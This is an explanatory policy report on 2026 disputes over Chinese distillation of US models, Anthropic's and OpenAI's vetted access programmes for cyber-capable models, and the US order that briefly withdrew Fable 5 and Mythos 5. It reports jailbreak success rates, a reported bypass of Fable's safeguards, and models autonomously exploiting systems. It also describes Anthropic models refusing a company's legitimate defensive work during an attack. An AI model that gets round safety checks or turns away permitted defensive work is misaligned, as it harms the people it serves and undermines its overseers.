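On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil US models. He did not name any companies. The memo commits the administration to sharing information about the campaigns with US developers, working with them on best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo is a policy statement, not a binding regulation, and no sanctions came with it.

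Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, eight days earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out extraction attacks or supplied the fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of attackers and vote on whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The bill would also let the president freeze their property.

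Just Security defends the president's discretion over sanctions, arguing that he can bargain with a threat he is free to withdraw. Automatic sanctions would remove that option. Industry groups worry about the work of screening customers, which would fall especially on cloud providers. Sanctions could also affect US companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

The administration's statements became harsher in July, when Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and Entity List designations for foreign companies that stole intellectual property. By mid-October, however, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer in response to the distillation claims, according to Zhou. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, had suggested that frontier developers' own defences could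 reduce the need for the government to step in.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not do much to prevent distillation. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and if Anthropic's account is correct, that did not stop the company from trying to distil Claude. A listing also does not close the gap in export law for foreign users who reach a model through the cloud.

Congress had not passed the Model Theft Act by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which was still under negotiation in late November (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, went to a House committee in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define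 distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026).

### Does distillation explain Chinese developers' progress?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from US models. The House committees went a little further in November and found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on such abilities. If Chinese companies caught up by copying rather than through their own ingenuity, US restrictions on selling them advanced chips may have worked better than they appear to. Anthropic supports those restrictions, so it has an interest in the copying explanation.

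The scale of the campaigns and MiniMax's quick switch to a new model are evidence that the developers found Claude's answers valuable. Chinese models also caught up somewhat during the alleged copying. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026 matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But the gap would also narrow if Chinese developers had simply become better at training models.

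Bessent told Fox Business that US authorities were finding "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones, according to TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model*. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model's text. If the finding is sound, it could be more direct evidence that those Chinese models trained on US outputs, but it would not show how much they learned from them. Some of the text could also have come from web pages that people wrote with a US model's help.

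The exchanges Anthropic disclosed are too few to have given a rival's model most of its general knowledge. At an average of 1,000 words per reply, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion words, while developers usually begin by training a large model on trillions. The replies could still matter a great deal, because developers use such material late in training, when a relatively small number of good examples can noticeably improve a model's coding or reasoning. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are an especially weak explanation for its success, although OpenAI's allegations concern further traffic that Anthropic could not have counted.

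Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Kratsios said that the US government had information that Moonshot used Fable to develop it. Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July, and for part of the time between, Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone. Hamit reports that some experts therefore doubt that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a model that it had largely finished. Kratsios would then be right about the copying, but it would explain only a small part of K3's performance. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which would also help explain K3's strength.

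The House committees said Chinese developers also draw on state investment funds, subsidised computing and training data bought from US companies. Kratsios himself wrote in April that distilled models do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular developer relies on distillation.

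On this evidence, distillation probably helped some Chinese developers catch up faster in coding and tool use, but the claim that it accounts for most of their progress is unproven. Anthropic's October defences may provide a rough test. If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude's reasoning, a cut of 90% or more should slow their next models, unless they can get similar material from another US developer.

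## Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for selected cyber defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI check each person or organisation individually before giving them access to their models' most advanced hacking abilities. An attacker may need only one answer, if it contains a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, whereas a rival developer needs thousands to train on. By the time the model's developer notices the misuse, the attacker already has the exploit.

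### Why the laboratories began to choose recipients

Security testers often want the same output as criminals, because they run exploits, with the owner's permission, to find out how serious a flaw is. One prompt that OpenAI has used to compare its models asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A tester could use the tool to show a client how exposed its laptops are, but a thief could use it to take over accounts, and nobody could tell from the prompt which of them wrote it.

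A developer that refuses all such requests also turns away defenders. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, and it had to use an open-source Chinese model.

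The choice between these two risks had become pressing in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. Until then, software owners had some protection because few people had the skill to make such discoveries. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, so it withheld the model from the public and chose the users itself.

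### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for selected cyber defenders, on 7 April 2026. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them or publish criteria for admission. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

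The partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan code, examine finished programs without the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks on a system made with its owner's permission. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

The published reporting duties were light for partners, who would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic made a firmer promise to publish, within 90 days, what it had learned and any fixed vulnerabilities it could safely disclose. It published a first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) after 45 days, reporting that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

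### The dispute over widening access

Organisations outside the project spent April and May lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic planned to admit more of them that spring, but the White House opposed the plan.

Anthropic argued for wider access on the grounds that defenders had only a short time to find and fix flaws before other developers built models with similar abilities. It expected this to happen soon, possibly with some developers who would not restrict their models. But each new recipient adds another way for access to leak, as the reported breach through a contractor in April suggested.

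The White House had opposed an expansion, but on 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, provided that each met its security requirements. It said it had first spent several weeks working closely with the US government and others. Axios put the new total at more than 200 companies and governments.

### Anthropic's three tiers

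Since 6 October 2026, defenders have been able to apply to use Anthropic's latest Mythos models through a published procedure. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides applicants into three tiers by the work they do.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. It is open to individuals as well as organisations, so independent bug hunters can now apply to use a Mythos model. Red Team Access is for organisations that write exploits and carry out authorised attacks, and by default up to 75 of an organisation's staff may use it. Specialized Access, limited to 25 users, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay one another. Anthropic and the US government review every application for this tier together, and Anthropic is moving the existing Glasswing members into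 it.

Even the highest tier does not permit every request. Anthropic prohibits all members from carrying out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, or causing physical damage. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also stay in place.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. In August 2026 OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for developing exploits and for advanced authorised testing.

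Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. OpenAI checks their government ID and runs a "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device for logging in that makes it harder for a thief with a stolen password to get into the account.

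An organisation applying to OpenAI fills in a form about its business and its planned security work, and the person who submits it goes through an ID check. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract that organisations accepted in August 2026, bans stealing passwords, copying out data without authority and helping sanctioned organisations. It also requires members to tell OpenAI when any important information in their application changes, so an honest member would report some of what a single check at signup would miss.

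OpenAI monitors how members use the models and can suspend a member at its "sole discretion", without a refund. Individuals also lose access if they stop using a qualifying security key. A failed identity check may be hard to contest, because OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also apologised for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' access to Blue and ask them to apply again.

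Red access gives defenders far more help than Blue access with advanced requests, such as for a chain of exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95%. Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests, but the general model itself still refuses nearly all requests of this kind.

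### Who gets the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied stricter limits to GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. The rating meant OpenAI judged that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

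The public version of Astra has safeguards against advanced cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still worked, but OpenAI also uses separate filters and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk.

At first only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the group included the US government and companies from its trusted access programme, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards.

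By late November it had only partly done so. Blue members could use Astra with fewer refusals only if their employer was also approved for Red. Other Blue members got the public version's safeguards. Members needed Red itself for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 5 November OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers. These customers need separate approval to use it, and by default their programs can reach it only from approved networks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

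### The published criteria

The two companies ask for similar things, but Anthropic is more specific about the evidence it accepts.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID for individuals; registration details for organisations | Photo ID; business details for organisations |
| Sector | Most sectors; top tier only for testers of critical systems | Most sectors; subsidies favour essential services |
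| Purpose | Described security work, matched to a tier | Authorised defensive work, matched to a tier |
| Security practice | Strong login checks and short-lived access keys; background checks on staff in higher tiers | Physical key for individuals; extra requirements for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Country | General bans on excluded regions and companies controlled from them | Unavailable in some regions, which the programme's guidance does not name |
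| Monitoring | Keeps users' data by default; staff can review automated warnings | Monitors use; does not automatically exempt members from data retention |
| Weight given to each factor | Not published | Not published |
| Share of applicants refused | Not published | Not published |
| Full list of members | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions in 2026, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Without a public list of restricted countries, a security researcher abroad may not know whether to buy a hardware key until their application fails.

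Applicants can check some of Anthropic's requirements for themselves, such as whether a testing firm holds a recognised accreditation. They cannot know beforehand whether Anthropic will find their description of their work convincing, and Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

### A hospital's security contractor applies

A regional hospital might hire a six-person company in Ohio to test its network. If the company wants a model to look for flaws in the hospital's systems and write exploits to confirm them, it needs Red Team Access from Anthropic, because this is offensive work done for a defensive purpose.

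The hospital cannot apply on the contractor's behalf, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply themselves. The contractor's owner gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number and verifies her own identity. The firm has no accreditation and has never received public credit for finding a vulnerability, so it uses the route for smaller firms. It must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security. It also needs a recent client reference or a redacted test report. It must confirm that it controls its staff's devices, restricts their outgoing network connections and has run background checks.

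Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed these reviews. If the owner's company meets the conditions for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits. The owner may have to accept a reviewer's judgement on whether a heavily edited test report is sufficient evidence. If Anthropic rejects the application, she can reapply after seven days.

Approval covers only the contractor's own systems. To work on the hospital's network, the contractor needs to make a second application, which takes about another week. Anthropic might approve a "managed service", in which the contractor's staff operate Claude and give the hospital only finished reports they have reviewed. The hospital's employees are not allowed to send requests to the model or see its unedited answers. If the tests expose patient records, the hospital also has to consider that Anthropic normally keeps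 data from members of the programme.

At OpenAI, the contractor would apply for Daybreak Red as a business. OpenAI's rules for client work are harder to interpret. Members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which seems to cover the hospital's network. But members may not use Daybreak for their customers, and OpenAI directs companies with "externally facing workflows" to a partner programme. A sensible reading is that the contractor's own staff may test the hospital but may not build Daybreak into a service the hospital uses. The owner would do well to ask OpenAI before starting, because it decides what falls within the approved scope and can suspend her company if it disagrees.

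### Do the programmes favour large US firms?

All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and ten are large companies. The contractor's experience shows that size can also matter under neutral rules. A large bank already has background checks, managed devices and staff to fill in forms, while a six-person company may have to buy or create all of this. OpenAI is also interested in whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and a company that protects thousands of clients can show this more easily than one that protects a single hospital.

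It makes sense to begin with large software companies, however, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals with no connection to Glasswing. The benefit is smaller for organisations that install updates slowly or depend on old, specialised software. Updates to widely used products also do not correct mistakes in how a particular hospital has set up its network.

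Cost is another obstacle. Organisations that run critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes OpenAI's response in September, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical help for groups such as water companies, local governments and community banks. OpenAI wants these groups to use the subsidised access within six months, starting in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

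That programme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies, including public hospitals. The pilot begins with a small group of public-sector and water-system defenders, so most hospitals would benefit only if it grows. By then OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, but it did not say how many were small or outside the United States.

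Anthropic's help for smaller defenders has focused on open-source software. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. Opening Defense Access to individuals in October probably did more for small defenders who know how to use the model.

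The results reported so far mostly concern the discovery of flaws. OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. The model also helped them write exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. IBTimes Australia notes that independent verification remains limited. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 per flaw, which may be good value for software on which much of the internet depends, but few small organisations could pay for a search on that scale.

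Anthropic acknowledged in May that its partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify and patch them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that users of Claude Security, a product built on a publicly available model, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By contrast, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. The comparison is rough, but a company can fix flaws in its own code at once, while an outsider must first convince a volunteer maintainer that a flaw is real. For many small defenders, a less powerful tool for their own systems may therefore be more useful than a place in a selective programme.

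The objection is harder to answer for independent researchers whose work requires exploits. They cannot apply for either company's offensive tier unless they form or join an organisation. Some told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their case is stronger because attackers can download Zhipu's open-weight model, which reportedly rivals Mythos Preview at building exploits, without approval.

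## The June 2026 US order to cut foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose the first users of its Mythos models based on their security work. The US Commerce Department used a different criterion, nationality, when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign users from Mythos 5, the newest Mythos model, and Fable 5, its public version. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later without having published a standard for imposing it.

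### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

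Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He wrote that the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that the requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

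Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept some distance to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

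A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department may bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change.

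| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed US institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions, with others under discussion |

Foreign Glasswing partners did not get Mythos 5 back as soon as the legal restriction ended. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about access for them and for the remaining US partners.

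### Who the order barred and why

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national". But Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that only US citizens could have kept access, and attributed the same description to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser. The letter is better evidence than either summary. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay that appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, explains that Lutnick used the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which covers roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, and organisations not incorporated in the US. Under the letter, a Brazilian with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, which a citizens-only rule would have prevented.

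Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Sacks said that a trusted partner had warned the government of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, that Amodei had said the risk was not serious, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that less capable models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same results.

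Lutnick wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Albergotti reported a more specific suspicion, from one unnamed person, that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order. Semafor later reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

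The government may have acted for both reasons. A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not by itself explain why the government also withdrew Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to partners that Anthropic had chosen. A suspicion about those partners would explain it better, but there is little public evidence for one.

A nationality test was a poor solution to either problem. American criminals can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as foreign criminals can, and a foreign intelligence officer would probably lie about their citizenship.

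### How one letter can create a licence requirement

BIS, the department's export-control agency, regulates goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A company exports such an item when it sends it out of the country. But people can also take knowledge of a technology abroad, so if a manufacturer in Texas shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

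BIS can change its controls by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through such a review.

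Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that public information about the models' hacking abilities supports a worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence to serve any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

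### Whether using a model is an export

Export law could apply to a model's weights, to particular outputs or to any use of the running model. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees but not ordinary users. The June order went much further by treating access to the model as an export.

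BIS's earlier statements count against that position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a provider does not export software just by letting people use it remotely, as long as it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the agency's website. In January the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which also suggests that House members did not think BIS already had this power.

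The deemed-export rule also requires that the company "release" technology or source code to the foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users see its answers but never its weights or source code.

The government could reply that a rival can use distillation to recover much of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the compiled program, yet BIS does not treat giving that program to a foreign person as a deemed export. The comparison favours Anthropic, though a court might decide that an express exception for compiled software is irrelevant to AI models.

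Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which ended the disruption Legion had complained about, so a court may never have to rule on the order.

### When a single answer is controlled technology

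One can argue for controlling particular answers without treating all access as an export. Just Security's contributors found that public models would supply information that is probably controlled, and the publication argues that US law already covers such answers. The regulations define controlled technology by what the information makes possible, whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

The law also requires each controlled answer to have an exporter. The user abroad is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. Because civil liability for illegal exports does not require fault, a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

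Developers have a partial defence, because the regulations exempt published information and much of what a model returns is already public. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Sending those instructions to one user does not publish them, even if anyone could have opened an account and asked for them.

Suppose an Indian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa uses a public model to help design industrial machinery. She asks about a general principle, and the model gives an explanation found in textbooks. The developer needs no licence to give her this information because it is already published.

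In the afternoon she describes a particular design problem. The model draws on many sources and its own calculations to produce detailed instructions for making a component on the US control list. No publication contains those instructions. If the instructions are required to develop the component, and if exporting that technology to India needs a licence, the developer has made an illegal deemed export. The engineer and the developer may both be unaware of it.

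The answer's legal status also depends on who receives it. Giving the same instructions to a colleague with a green card would not be a deemed export. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen before she asked, the law would treat the answer as an export to Canada, which might not need a licence.

A nationality check could therefore show that the engineer is Indian, but someone would still have to work out which of the model's answers to her were controlled. According to Just Security, an expert may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, while the model replies in seconds. Barring her would prevent the illegal answer, but it would also deny her the textbook explanation and every other harmless answer.

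This theory supports the June order less than it may appear to. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models but identified no controlled outputs. When a customer opens an account, the answers that might break the law do not yet exist. The government would have to show that the risk of such answers justified denying foreign users all other answers too, which depends on how well Fable's safeguards worked.

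### Why a nationality test shut out Americans

Anthropic said it shut the models down globally because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the order also covered, and would have cut off Americans travelling abroad.

Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick, but some would have lied. Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and one in a thousand got past the check, 100,000 people would have had unauthorised access. Few companies would take that risk when they are liable regardless of fault.

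Checking documents is more reliable but takes longer, and the usual documents may not establish a user's citizenship or immigration status. A driving licence can confirm a user's identity without showing her citizenship, and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder also has a green card. Developers would also need to know who uses each company account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

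Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 is more open to question, because it knew the few organisations that had the model and could perhaps have asked each one to keep its foreign staff away from it. But large software companies employ many foreign engineers, and a partner would have had to identify them all before anyone used the model again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The June 26 letter removed the need to identify foreign staff by exempting those employed by any listed organisation, so access to Mythos 5 then depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

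### Foreign employees of US laboratories

The June 12 order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problems that worried the government. A control on all access could have the same effect.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading US laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the laboratories' engineers from using their own best models. This overstates the effect, because people born abroad include naturalised citizens and green-card holders, whom the export rules do not count as foreign persons. The rules would still exclude researchers on temporary visas, whom a laboratory could not easily replace.

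Homeland Security Newswire cites a report that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order.

President Trump took a more cooperative approach about a week before the Anthropic letter, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint security exercises and help companies with "personnel vetting". Help with vetting could be valuable because employers can't see what intelligence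 agencies know about a candidate.

Homeland Security Newswire argues that the government should publish a clear framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of their work. Laboratories could combine this with what Just Security calls technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, an employer screens staff, limits their access to what each job requires, logs their use of sensitive systems and audits regularly. A German researcher could then improve a model's writing without being able to run tests that draw out weapons information. This takes more work than a ban but lets the laboratory keep the researcher.

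### The administration's case

Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. He said Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to deal with a flaw that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. If he is right, the "is informed" letter closed within hours a weakness that would have stayed open for months while a new regulation was written.

Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, as some reports about Amazon's chief executive had suggested. The administration could also point out that within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to some future models and faster warnings of misuse.

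The amount of danger the order averted depends on whose description of the flaw is right. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre, carries out assessments of this kind. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their opinion fairly, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had acted against. However, the new safeguard blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

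### The missing standard

Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority for the order is plausible, but objects that the government applied no stated standard to disputed facts. A developer could not tell how strong its safeguards had to be or how to get an order lifted. He wants Congress to decide when the government may block a frontier model and by what process.

Members of Congress from both parties raised the same problem. On 18 June, four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria.

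A published standard would also have made it easier to answer the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

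Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

No developer can promise safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so a standard that demanded perfection would keep every frontier model off the market. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Their draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If weaker models can match what Amazon found, that finding would score low on the first measure. Anthropic would benefit from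 a scale that treated most flaws in its safeguards as minor, so the government would need to test the scores itself.

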